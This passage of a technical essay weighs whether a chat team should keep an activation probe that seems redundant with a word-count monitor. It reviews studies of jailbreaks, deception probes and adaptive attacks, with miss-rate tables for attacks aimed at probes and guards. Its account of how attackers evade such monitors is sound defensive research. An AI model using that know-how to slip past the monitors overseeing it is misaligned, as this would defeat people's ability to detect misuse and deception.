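The closest case to dropping a redundant monitor comes from genetics. Researchers predict traits from genetic variants, many of which are near-duplicates, so they often group similar variants and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different choice of representatives. The predictors performed about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance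 on the two populations was only 0.135. The choice of variants therefore mattered for non-British participants even though it had made little difference for British ones, and a standard method of choosing them did no better than the rest.

D'Amour and colleagues describe the cause as a lack of "positivity", meaning the data lack the combinations of features needed to tell the candidate models apart. The chat team's benchmark has no requests with the signal but without the cue.

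None of these examples involves an attacker, but the paper also analyses a simple theoretical model in which someone chooses a small shift in the data to harm one particular predictor. The shift triples that predictor's error but barely affects another predictor with the same original error. Similarly, an attack aimed at either the probe or the baseline monitor may have little effect on the other. But the result depends on the two predictors having independently chosen random features, and a probe and a baseline that rely on the same cue are not independent in this way.

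*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested spam filters against simulated attacks. Each filter looked for a limited set of words, chosen by one of two methods. One method considered only accuracy, while the other also considered how many words a spammer would have to change to avoid detection. Without an attack, the filters showed no statistically significant difference. Under attack, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the filters built with evasion in mind always caught significantly more spam, even when the simulated attacker had only approximate knowledge of the filter. A developer who compared the filters only on ordinary email would have had no reason to prefer the more secure ones.

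Zhang and colleagues also discuss earlier findings that shrinking a filter's vocabulary can make it easier to evade without reducing its ordinary accuracy. However, *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) proposes using feature selection as a defence, so removing features may not always harm security.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point more exact. It considers causal models that fit the observed data equally well but disagree about the effect of an intervention. The paper proves that any method that learns only from observation has a worst-case expected error of at least half the largest disagreement between two such models. More data doesn't lower this limit if the same combinations are still missing. Similar reasoning applies to the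 chat team's probe. It catches none of the attacked requests if r is 0 and 90 percent if r is 1, so a forecast based only on the benchmark must be wrong by at least 45 percentage points in one of these cases.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained image classifiers on 60,000 handwritten digits in which ink colour was related to the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' outputs differed from labels based on the digits' shapes on 26 percent of the edits. Labels based only on ink colour differed from the shape labels equally often. More testing on ordinary images would not have shown this difference.

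Probes that score the same on one kind of text can also score differently on another. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) compared two deception probes on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The first was trained on plainly written examples, and the second on those plus examples in four styles, such as pirate speech and poetry. Both scored an AUROC of 1.000 on plain text. On four other styles that neither had seen in training, the first averaged 0.921 and the second 0.983. On sarcastic text, the first scored 0.793 and the second 0.932. Both probes read the same layer of the same model, so the difference came from the training examples.

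The more robust probe in this comparison may still not detect deception as such. Kumar created the deceptive examples by instructing the model to lie, and found that a probe trained on the plain examples scored almost equally well whether or not the model had given a false answer, so that probe may be detecting the instruction. Kumar thinks the probe with more varied training may only have learned correlates of the instruction that better survive a change of style. An r above zero is ambiguous in the same way. It would show that the signal remained after one cue was removed, but the signal might be another cue that the attacker has not yet removed.

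Tests on altered cases can sometimes predict how real changes will affect a model. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tested medical image classifiers on images altered to simulate a different scanner or a different sex of patient. The results correctly predicted whether performance on real images would rise or fall in every scanner comparison and in 83 percent of the sex comparisons. An attacker, however, chooses changes that the monitor handles badly, so correctly predicting the effect of a different scanner offers limited reassurance about an attack.

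### When redundancy does carry over

Redundancy on the benchmark implies redundancy under attack if r is zero. This can happen if the probe's output depends only on whether the cue is present, for every possible text and not just for those in the benchmark. Neither monitor then flags a text once the cue is removed. If the probe relies only partly on the cue, r would probably be lower but not zero.

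The signal can also be distinct from the cue but disappear when the cue is removed. A model might represent a request as dangerous only because it contains the word "poison". If the attacker uses an obscure synonym, the model may never compute that the request is dangerous, and even a probe that reads danger correctly will detect nothing. Whether this helps the attacker depends on the task. A model can translate a recipe without representing what it is for, but would have more trouble improving it.

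A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train the language model to raise this score, so it tends to learn to exploit the reward model's errors, somewhat as an attacker would exploit a monitor's. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each model size on each of three tasks. Accuracy on held-out data varied little within each group, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

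This disagreement suggests that several reward models might correct each other's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five usually gave better results than single models, especially when the members had separate pretraining. But all five models sometimes rewarded the same surface cue, and training exploited these shared errors. The share of answers formatted as lists rose from roughly 8 percent in the original preference data to about 50 percent, and summaries doubled in length. The better results with separate pretraining suggest that a probe may share more weaknesses with another probe on the same model than with a monitor built on a different model, although the experiment did not test probes.

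A low r doesn't necessarily mean that the activations have lost the information, because r describes one trained probe. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on one source of deceptive answers had AUROCs between 0.606 and 0.874 on three other kinds of deception. New probes trained on those other kinds, using only the 100 main dimensions of the activations, reached between 0.869 and 0.950. The information was present throughout, but the original probe used the wrong direction to detect it. Finding that one probe is redundant under attack therefore doesn't show that every probe would be.

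### What the second monitor costs

Even a probe with a high r may not be worth keeping. In the example, adding the probe doesn't reduce detection because it raises no false alarms beyond the baseline's. On live traffic, it probably would raise some. For instance, a nurse asking about overdoses might trigger the probe but not the baseline. To keep total false alarms at 1 percent, the team would then have to raise a threshold and lose some detection.

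Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this reduces detection of unattacked requests from 90 to 85 percent. If r is 0.7, the two monitors together catch 0.85 × 0.7 = 59.5 percent of attacked requests. Let a be the share of harmful requests that attackers have altered to remove the cue. The share of all harmful requests that the team catches is

baseline alone: 0.90 × (1 − a)

both monitors: 0.85 × (1 − a) + 0.595 × a

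The baseline alone and the pair catch the same number of harmful requests when 0.05 × (1 − a) = 0.595 × a, where a is the share of harmful requests that are attacked. This gives a = 0.05 / 0.645, or about 7.8 percent, and above that share the pair catches more. If 20 of 1,000 harmful requests are attacked, the baseline alone catches 882 and the pair about 845. If 200 are attacked, the baseline catches 720 and the pair 799.

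For other values of r, the break-even share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.85r).

| r | Attacked requests caught by both monitors together | Share of attacks at which the probe pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | never |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 25.5% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 59.5% | 8% |
| 1 | 85% | 6% |

The exact value of r matters a great deal to the decision below 0.3 but makes little difference above about 0.5. At zero, the team loses 5 points of detection and gains nothing. The calculation also assumes that the share r is the same at the stricter threshold. If the attack weakens the signal without removing it, fewer requests will exceed the stricter threshold, and the true break-even share will be larger.

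A team that doesn't know r can use its expected value in the formula, because the benefit is proportional to r. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that r is 0.7 and a 90 percent chance that it is zero. The expected value is then 0.07, and the probe is worth adding only if at least about 46 percent of harmful requests are attacked. A modest chance of catching attacks is therefore a weak reason to add a probe with these drawbacks, however little compute it uses.

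The loss in detection on unattacked requests matters as much as r. When Zhang and colleagues tuned their spam filter, they decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 1 percent in detection without an attack. If the chat team could hold its loss to one percentage point, so that the pair caught 89 percent of unattacked requests, the break-even share at r = 0.7 would fall from 8 percent to 1.6 percent. Even with an expected r of 0.07, it would be about 14 percent.

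The team may also consider missing an attacked request worse than missing an ordinary one, because people who disguise their requests may be more determined to cause harm. If it is five times as bad, the break-even share falls to about 1.7 percent, with r = 0.7 and the original 5-point loss.

The detection rates in these calculations are probably too high. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes tested on data unlike their training data caught only 1.8 to 7.5 percent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, even with no attacker. If the chat team's two monitors together caught 7.5 percent of attacked requests, and the probe still lowered detection of unaltered harmful requests by 5 percentage points, adding the probe would increase total detections only if attackers had altered more than 40 percent of all harmful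 requests.

The share of attacked requests is hard to estimate. A team that runs only the baseline can't count attacked requests from its alarms, because an attack that removes the cue raises no alarm. The share may also grow once people learn which cue the baseline uses, so an estimate from the first weeks of a service could be too low a year later.

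## How easily surface baselines are gamed

The argument for keeping the chat team's probe starts from the claim that an evader can easily change surface cues without giving up the harmful result, but this is true only of some cues. A user who hides a harmful question in a long story could drop the story and get an equally useful answer, so the length of the request is an incidental cue. A user who wants to misuse a particular medicine has to identify it to get a useful answer, so if the medicine has only one name, that name is a needed cue. Length, tone and template are usually incidental, while technical terms are often needed, although many have synonyms.

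### What a change costs

The theory of this contest comes from work on spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer looks for the cheapest altered message that the filter lets through, and uses it only if

c(x, x′) < G

where x is the original message, x′ is the altered one, c is the cost of turning one into the other, and G is what the spammer gains by getting through. A filter is hard to game if even the cheapest evasion costs more than G. Its accuracy on unaltered messages doesn't reveal this.

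Rewriting a dangerous request to evade a monitor has two main drawbacks for the person making it. It takes effort, and the new version may get a vaguer or less useful answer. Changing a cue the request depends on has both drawbacks, while changing an incidental cue takes only effort, and language models have made that effort small.

A word-count classifier usually adds up contributions from both kinds of cue. Leaving out some details of TF-IDF, its score is

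score = b + I + N

where b is a constant, I is the total contribution of the incidental words and N that of the needed ones. An evader can change I freely but not N. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is zero and the alarm threshold is 2. A stock opening phrase contributes 1.8 and the name of the medicine 0.9, so the original request scores 2.7 and raises an alarm. Without the opening it scores 0.9 and doesn't. The team could lower the threshold to 0.8, but the classifier would then flag every pharmacist who mentions the medicine. If 10 of every 1,000 requests that name it are harmful, 990 of every 1,000 alarms would be false.

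Cues that a harmful request needs can often cause false alarms, because harmless requests on the same subject need the same words. These cues don't guarantee an alarm either, since the baseline may treat other words in the request as evidence of harmlessness that outweighs them.

Ordinary training gives the most weight to the words that best separate the labelled examples, regardless of how hard those words would be for an evader to change. *False Sense of Security* reports accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, for classifiers that only counted single words and word pairs in harmful and harmless inputs. Those datasets evidently contain many verbal cues, but the accuracies don't show how many of them an evader would have to keep.

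### Removing the cues

Cue-removal tests show how much a monitor relied on the removed cues. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* applies two such tests to TF-IDF and to a probe. The keyword holdout drops every test example that contains any of the 50 words most predictive for TF-IDF. The matched set contains equal numbers of positive and negative examples with similar vocabulary. TF-IDF learned from all the labelled training texts, about 5,100 for toxicity. The researchers trained the probe on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred it to the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, using unlabelled texts to learn how the two models' activations correspond. The table gives AUROC.

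| Task | Monitor | Standard test | Keyword holdout | Matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| Sentiment | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Jailbreaking | TF-IDF | 0.982 | undefined | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaking | Probe | 0.934 | undefined | 0.778 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
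| Moderation | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |

On toxicity, the probe's lead over TF-IDF grows from 0.05 on the standard test to 0.22 with the keywords held out and 0.15 with matched vocabulary. TF-IDF still ranks toxic texts well above chance without its 50 best words, so the remaining vocabulary must contain further cues. On sentiment, TF-IDF loses 0.14 with the keywords held out but only 0.01 with matched vocabulary. How much a baseline's score drops can therefore depend on how the researchers remove the cues.

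A jailbreak is a text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Every jailbreak in this test set contained at least one of the 50 words, so the holdout left only harmless examples, and AUROC is undefined for both monitors. The paper infers that jailbreaking in this benchmark is strongly lexical, but this doesn't mean the words are easy to change. The jailbreaks may need those words to work, or the words may be incidental and appear often because users copied them from one another. Nobody rewrote the jailbreaks and tried them again, so the test can't distinguish these cases.

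With matched vocabulary, TF-IDF and the probe each lose about 0.155 on jailbreaking, and TF-IDF stays ahead. The probe seems to have relied on the distinctive vocabulary about as heavily as TF-IDF did.

Moderation comes closest to the chat team's situation, because the two monitors nearly tie on the standard test, with TF-IDF slightly ahead. The probe scores higher on both altered sets, but its 95 percent intervals are wide (0.72 to 1.0 on the holdout and 0.70 to 0.82 on the matched set), and both include TF-IDF's score. This is weak evidence that a probe can tie with a word count on a standard test and still do better on altered data.

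The holdout is also harder on TF-IDF than on the probe. The researchers chose the 50 words because TF-IDF relied on them, but did not look for the cues the probe relied on most. The probe's score for toxicity even rises slightly, perhaps because the remaining examples are easier for it.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used misleading cues instead of removing cues. For each request, its monitors predict whether an AI agent would need outside information, whether it would need to do calculation or other processing, and whether it would change anything in an outside system. These three yes-or-no labels make eight classes, so random guessing would get all three labels right 12.5 percent of the time. One misleading request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the agent must look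 up live stock, but the request already contains the answer.

The researchers trained every monitor on the same 1,600 ordinary requests, then tested each on another 920 ordinary requests and 220 misleading ones. The table shows how often each monitor got all three labels right.

| Monitor | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word counts and runs of characters | 85.98% | 35.91% |
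| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |

Word counts lost 45 percentage points, while the probe lost 34. Where the misleading cue concerned the need for processing, word counts were right on that label only 44 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss, while the probe was right 67 percent of the time. Probes on three other models scored between 58 and 62 percent on the misleading set. Sentence embeddings lost as much as word counts, so using more than single words was not enough to prevent the drop.

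However, the probe was 11 points ahead on ordinary requests, so it was never redundant with word counts, and its performance on misleading requests doesn't show how a redundant monitor would have done. The task also isn't harm detection. Choo and colleagues kept only misleading requests that passed a check in which Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, predicted the labels without seeing the intended ones, so a good text monitor could presumably classify most of these requests correctly. The test therefore shows an advantage over simple baselines but gives no reason to expect one over a good text monitor.

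### Word counts that hold up

Some surface baselines barely change when someone rewrites the text to fool a detector. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested two classifiers on 505 autobiographical stories, 262 of them invented. One classifier was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used counts of words and short phrases. GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the invented stories to seem truthful to human readers. In the guided condition, but not the unguided one, it received findings from research on how liars write.

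| Invented stories | Fine-tuned: accuracy | Fine-tuned: lies flagged | Fine-tuned: truths flagged | Word counts: accuracy | Word counts: lies flagged | Word counts: truths flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 80% | 24% | 0.64 | 80% | 54% |
| Unguided rewriting | 0.71 | 65% | 23% | 0.64 | 81% | 54% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.77 | 77% | 23% | 0.65 | 82% | 54% |

The unguided rewriting lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 7 percentage points but did not affect the word-count classifier's. This is only weak evidence against the claim that simple baselines are easier to game, because the word-count classifier's accuracy was already little better than the 0.52 it would get by calling every story invented. It still flagged about four in five lies, but only because it flagged more than half of all stories, including 54 percent of the true ones, which is too many false alarms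 for a chat service. Even after the unguided rewriting, the fine-tuned model had the higher AUROC, 0.75 against 0.68. The guided rewriting raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85, so a rewrite intended to help a liar can make the lie easier to detect.

A stable but weak monitor could still be useful if it caught the lies that the fine-tuned model began to miss. Kleinberg and colleagues did not report how much the two classifiers' errors overlapped, so their results don't show whether it did.

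The unguided rewriting also accidentally strengthened another surface cue, length. True stories averaged about 311 words, while invented ones averaged 275 before the rewriting and 206 after it. If story lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a rule that flags short stories would have an AUROC of about 0.60 on the originals and about 0.83 after the rewriting, which would beat the fine-tuned model. Changing one cue can therefore expose an evader through another, at least if the evader doesn't know what the monitor measures.

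The second experiment in the same paper tested an evader who knew how the classifier made its decisions. The researchers chose the word-count classifier as the target partly because neither earlier kind of rewriting had lowered its accuracy. They gave a newer model, GPT-4o, information about how the classifier worked and had it rewrite the invented stories. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0.51 and its AUROC to 0.48. It flagged 55 percent of the lies and 54 percent of the true stories, so its alarms carried practically no information. Its earlier resistance to rewriting aimed at human readers did not predict this failure.

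In this study, an informed evader could defeat the word counts with little change to the lie's meaning or realism. The rewritten stories averaged 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and none scored below 0.80. A separate group of people rated how realistically each story followed from a summary of the event. The rewritten stories scored 3.85 out of 5 and the originals 3.89, a difference that was not statistically significant.

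The study supports the claim about surface cues better than the cue-removal tests do, because it measured both the fall in detection and the damage to the content. It is a limited guide to monitoring, though, because an invented story about a holiday can use almost any vocabulary, whereas a request for technical help may require specific words. The classifier also performed poorly before the attack. Kleinberg and colleagues did not test a comparable attack on the fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two an informed evader would find harder to fool.

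People also judged the rewritten stories by how detailed each one seemed. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.61 on stories rewritten to defeat the word counts. When GPT-4o aimed to fool human readers instead, the ratings fell to chance (0.50), while the word counts kept an accuracy of 0.63. Neither method was good, but an attack on one left the other working about as well as before. Supporters of a redundant probe hope for this kind of result, but GPT-4o was told to defeat only one method at a time. A person who knew about both might have defeated both.

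In a follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared how people and a language model rewrite false statements to mislead a classifier. The language model made larger changes and produced language that almost exclusively signalled truth, while people moved some of the relevant cues in opposite directions. Easy access to language models may therefore matter as much as the evader's own skill when a team estimates how hard it is to evade a monitor by changing the wording.

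Word counts, in the form of TF-IDF, also did fairly well in a set of nine tasks about the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released the tasks in 2026 and tested probes, TF-IDF, and GPT-5.2 acting as a text monitor, on both familiar data and data from other subjects. On data from other subjects, TF-IDF was competitive with the probes on average, and both did slightly better than GPT-5.2. The average covers only seven tasks, and the results differ greatly between them.

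The researchers scored most tasks by multiplying the detection rate by the share of negative cases that the monitor left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. In one task, the monitor had to tell whether a model agreed with a user because the user had stated a preference. When the subject changed from moral dilemmas to sarcasm, the probes and the text monitors fell to about chance, and TF-IDF lost the least. In another task, the user reported what a Stanford professor thought the answer was, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had deferred to the professor. TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40 on a new subject, while an attention probe scored 0.67. In a third task, the monitor had to tell whether an answer was unusual for the model. TF-IDF kept 98 percent of its score on unfamiliar data, but it was no better than guessing on either kind of data, scoring 0.246 on familiar data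 and 0.241 on unfamiliar data.

Length could have revealed the answer in several tasks. For example, one task is to predict whether a model will soon stop reasoning, and longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end. Ivanova and colleagues grouped the test examples into 500-token bands with equal numbers of positive and negative cases in each, so a rule that used only length would do little better than chance. TF-IDF still beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin on this task, so it must have learned something from the wording.

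In another task, where the model could use a command to delete itself, the researchers paired conversations with the same number of turns and then matched the length of the last message. They also matched lengths in the two tasks about unusual answers and unusual amounts of reasoning. They describe no such matching for the task about user preferences, so length may have helped TF-IDF there.

These results show that word counts can remain useful when the subject changes, though not always. McKenzie and colleagues' TF-IDF classifier did far worse than their probe on outside data. But no one in the reasoning tasks chose words to avoid detection, and an evader may be able to quickly remove a cue even if it recurs in new data.

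### Retraining and secrecy

A defender of the surface baseline can reply that no team would leave it unchanged while people evaded it. The team could collect examples of the new wording and retrain the classifier, which takes very little compute. How much this helps depends on how quickly each side adapts. If evaders need E days to find a wording that works after each retraining, and the team takes another L days to retrain, the evaders succeed for a share

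L / (L + E)

of the time. With L = 28 and E = 2, they succeed 93 percent of the time. If they also need 28 days, they succeed half the time.

The delay comes mostly from finding examples, because requests that evade the baseline raise no alarm. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives a rough idea of how many labels a word-count method like TF-IDF needs. On the standard toxicity test, TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.668 with 25 labelled texts, 0.740 with 100, 0.836 with 500 and 0.904 with all of them. The 500 texts included only about 38 toxic ones. If one request in 10,000 is a successful evasion, a team reading requests at random would have to read about 380,000 to find 38. A probe that adds little on the benchmark could shorten this search if it caught even some of the evasions.

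Retraining works much faster when many people use the same wording. On jailbreaking, TF-IDF reached 0.842 with 25 labelled texts and 0.934 with 100, presumably because the jailbreaks shared much of their vocabulary. The figures for both tasks come from ordinary test data, not from texts written to evade a classifier. If a jailbreak circulates online and thousands of users paste it in, a retrained word-count classifier could soon catch most copies. It would do less against a person who rewords each request, because the wording in the new examples may never appear again.

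The team could also prepare for evasion in advance. Dalvi and colleagues calculated the spammer's best response and trained a filter to allow for it. In their spam experiments, it greatly outperformed a filter trained in the standard way. But the calculation assumed that each side knew the other's trade-offs, and a chat team can only guess how much a change of wording hinders its users. Zhang and colleagues used a similar idea in spam filters that favoured words that were harder to evade. Both approaches in effect give more weight to needed cues. This works only as far as such cues exist and aren't equally common in harmless requests.

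The study of invented stories offers some evidence that keeping a baseline secret makes it harder to game. Rewriting substantially lowered the word-count classifier's accuracy only when the rewriting model had information about the classifier. A baseline trained on a public dataset is harder to keep secret, since an outsider could train a similar one.

An evader can also learn from the monitor's decisions. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an adversary who can't see inside a filter but can submit messages and observe which ones it blocks. They proved that against linear classifiers, which include most TF-IDF classifiers, this adversary can find an evasion that changes the message nearly as little as possible. The number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, so a larger vocabulary doesn't prevent the attack. If each feature is either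 present or absent and all changes count equally, the evasion needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

A service can make trial and error harder by limiting attempts, closing accounts or delaying its response to an alarm. These measures protect a classifier that uses thousands of words more than they protect a length rule, because a user who sees a long request blocked and a shorter version answered has already learned most of the length rule.

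A team can make a surface baseline harder to game by retraining it or keeping it secret, but it can do the same with a probe. If the team plans to retrain its baseline every month, it should compare it with a probe retrained just as often. Comparing a regularly updated word count with a probe that hasn't been updated for a year, or the reverse, would mostly measure the effect of updating.

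## Whether internal signals survive attacks on the text

The case for keeping the chat team's probe also depends on the second premise, that an evader who can easily rewrite a request can't change the model's internal signals as easily. The evader here is an outsider who controls only the text. In published tests, probes often remain somewhat useful when the outsider is only trying to fool the model, but they do much worse when the outsider targets the probe.

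### What a probe learns to read

Internal signals could plausibly survive attacks on the text because a disguised request has to get past the monitor and still be intelligible to the model. If a user translates a harmful question into another language, a word-count classifier trained on English can use almost none of the text, but if the model gives useful help, its activations should still contain some trace of the request's purpose.

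However, a probe may not read that trace. Training gives weight to whatever separates the labelled examples, which may be their tone or topic. Suppose a probe computes

score = a × z + b × s

where z is 1 if the activations represent a harmful purpose, s is 1 if they represent the tone typical of harmful requests in the training data, and both are otherwise 0. Training sets the weights a and b. If every harmful training example has that tone and no harmless one does, three different probes look equally good:

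| Weights | Harmful training example | Harmless training example | Harmful request in a new tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 1.5, all three monitors classify the training data perfectly, but only the first catches the request in a new tone. All three read activations, so reading activations isn't enough to make a monitor robust. The probes in *False Sense of Security* were apparently closer to the third monitor.

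A change of tone can badly degrade a probe, as it did with Kumar's deception probes. On plain text, probes on all four sizes of Gemma 3 had AUROCs of at least 0.998. When the models answered in eight other styles, the mean AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-weight model and to 0.485, about chance, on the largest model, which has 27 billion weights. Kumar attributes the drop to the probes having learned small stylistic differences between the honest and deceptive examples. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so they erase more of those differences.

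Probes trained on plain text and four of the styles averaged 0.979 on the other four styles for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failure. For the largest model, though, varied training explains only the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. Most of the recovery from 0.485 came with switching to a different layer. Both layers scored almost perfectly on plain text, so a team choosing between them on a plain-text benchmark could not have known that one would do much worse on other styles.

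On plain text from the largest model, a TF-IDF classifier, which relies on word counts, scored slightly below chance and about 0.52 below the probe. The probe must have been using information that the word counts didn't capture, but it still failed when the style changed. Kumar didn't choose the styles to defeat the probe, and someone trying to defeat it might need a smaller change.

### Attacks aimed at the model

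Patel and Wang (2024) made an early version of the claim that internal signals survive attack in *Activation Monitoring*. They report that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, false alarm rate and handling of new kinds of data. The probes were also more robust to attack, whatever level of access the attacker had, and their errors were uncorrelated with those of the text classifiers. If two monitors each miss 30 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, only 9 percent of attacks get past both. Patel and Wang therefore recommend several layers of defence.

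Later results are less favourable. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) compared a plain probe with two guards, which are text monitors fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content. Each monitor was tested on detecting harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, under four published families of jailbreak. Three apply fixed templates or translations to a request, while the fourth, AutoDAN, searches automatically for a version that the model will answer. None of the attacks in this first test took the monitors into account. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, with its AUROC in brackets.

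| Jailbreak family | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 64% (0.72) | 61% (0.93) | 33% (0.97) |
| DeepInception | 85% (0.82) | 77% (0.87) | 86% (0.87) |
| Multilingual | 66% (0.44) | 39% (0.92) | 62% (0.95) |
| AutoDAN | 90% (0.41) | 88% (0.79) | 75% (0.87) |

The probe's AUROC is at least as high as that of Qwen3Guard, the better guard, on every attack family, but it misses fewer harmful responses than Qwen3Guard on two families and more on two. The two measures differ most on the Multilingual attacks, where the probe has an AUROC of 0.95 but misses 62 percent of harmful responses. It scores most harmful responses above most harmless ones, but fewer than half of the harmful responses score above the few highest-scoring harmless ones. Llama Guard misses only slightly more on these attacks, 66 percent, even though its AUROC is below chance.

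Aremu and colleagues infer that harmfulness remains in the activations when an attack disguises the text. The probe's AUROCs, all 0.87 or higher, support this. But Qwen3Guard reads only text and still scores between 0.79 and 0.93, so the attacks can't have removed the evidence from the text either. One reason may be that these monitors judge the response, which the attacker controls only indirectly. A heavily disguised request can produce an openly harmful answer, and a word-count classifier trained on answers might catch it too.

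Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, also found that probes can catch the responses that jailbreaks produce. They fine-tuned a safety-trained 14-billion-parameter model on harmless data, which weakened its defences so much that jailbreaks succeeded 50.0 percent of the time. Blocking the responses that a probe flagged reduced that rate to 4.2 percent and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. These jailbreaks, too, targeted the model and not the probe.

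The study by Kramár and colleagues is closer to the chat team's situation because both use probes that read requests. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. They trained the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations. The tests also included known jailbreaks, an automated red-teaming set, and very long requests with the harmful part before, after or between large amounts of code.

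If 200 tokens out of 900,000 are harmful, they contribute only about 0.02 percent of an averaging probe's score. The design that the researchers selected for further experiments instead scores every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

score = max over t of ( Σ αⱼ vⱼ / Σ αⱼ )

The sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t. vⱼ measures how harmful token j looks, and αⱼ is the weight it receives. The selected probe does this calculation with ten separate sets of weights. The MultiMax design in the table keeps only the highest-scoring token for each set of weights and adds up the results. The first five numeric columns give the share of attacks missed, and the last gives the false-alarm rate on ordinary long requests.

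| Monitor | Short | Long | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax on an attention probe | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

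The averaging probe misses 70.5 percent of the known jailbreaks, and the selected probe misses 2.4 percent. Both read the same model's activations, so the activations still contained a usable signal that the averaging probe failed to pick up. The selected probe misses jailbreaks less often than it misses short attacks without one. Perhaps the jailbreaks themselves look suspicious. If so, the probe may be relying partly on their templates, which an evader could change.

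MultiMax flags 44 percent of ordinary long requests and 70 percent of harmless multi-turn security conversations, as the last column shows. A monitor that raises alarms this often will miss few attacks of any kind, which makes MultiMax seem the most robust.

The selected probe missed 42.5 percent of the automated red-teaming attacks, about twice as many as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another model had rewritten each attack to disguise it, and the researchers checked that Gemini's answer was still harmful. They call this set adaptive, but the rewriting model received no feedback from a monitor. An earlier version gave an attacking model feedback on its success, but the researchers found it not significantly better than a single rewrite. The set therefore measures how well the monitors detect disguised attacks, and a persistent attacker who studied the probe might evade it more often.

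Probe design also mattered in tests by Cunningham and colleagues, which included prompts from red-teamers attacking other classifiers. Their probe, which smooths its scores along the text, performed between two text classifiers that use about 2 and 9 percent as much compute as the monitored model. A probe that averages over the whole text did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6 percent.

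### Attacks aimed at the probe

Aremu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows how the deployed monitor works but can't query it, and so practises on a stand-in monitor. They changed AutoDAN to favour attacks that evaded the stand-in, then measured how many of the resulting harmful responses the deployed monitor missed, again at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

| Deployed monitor | Stand-in | Missed, ordinary AutoDAN | Missed, adaptive AutoDAN |
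|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | A smaller Qwen3Guard | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | A smaller Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Plain probe | Another probe, trained separately | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | A watermark with a different key | 68% | 37% |

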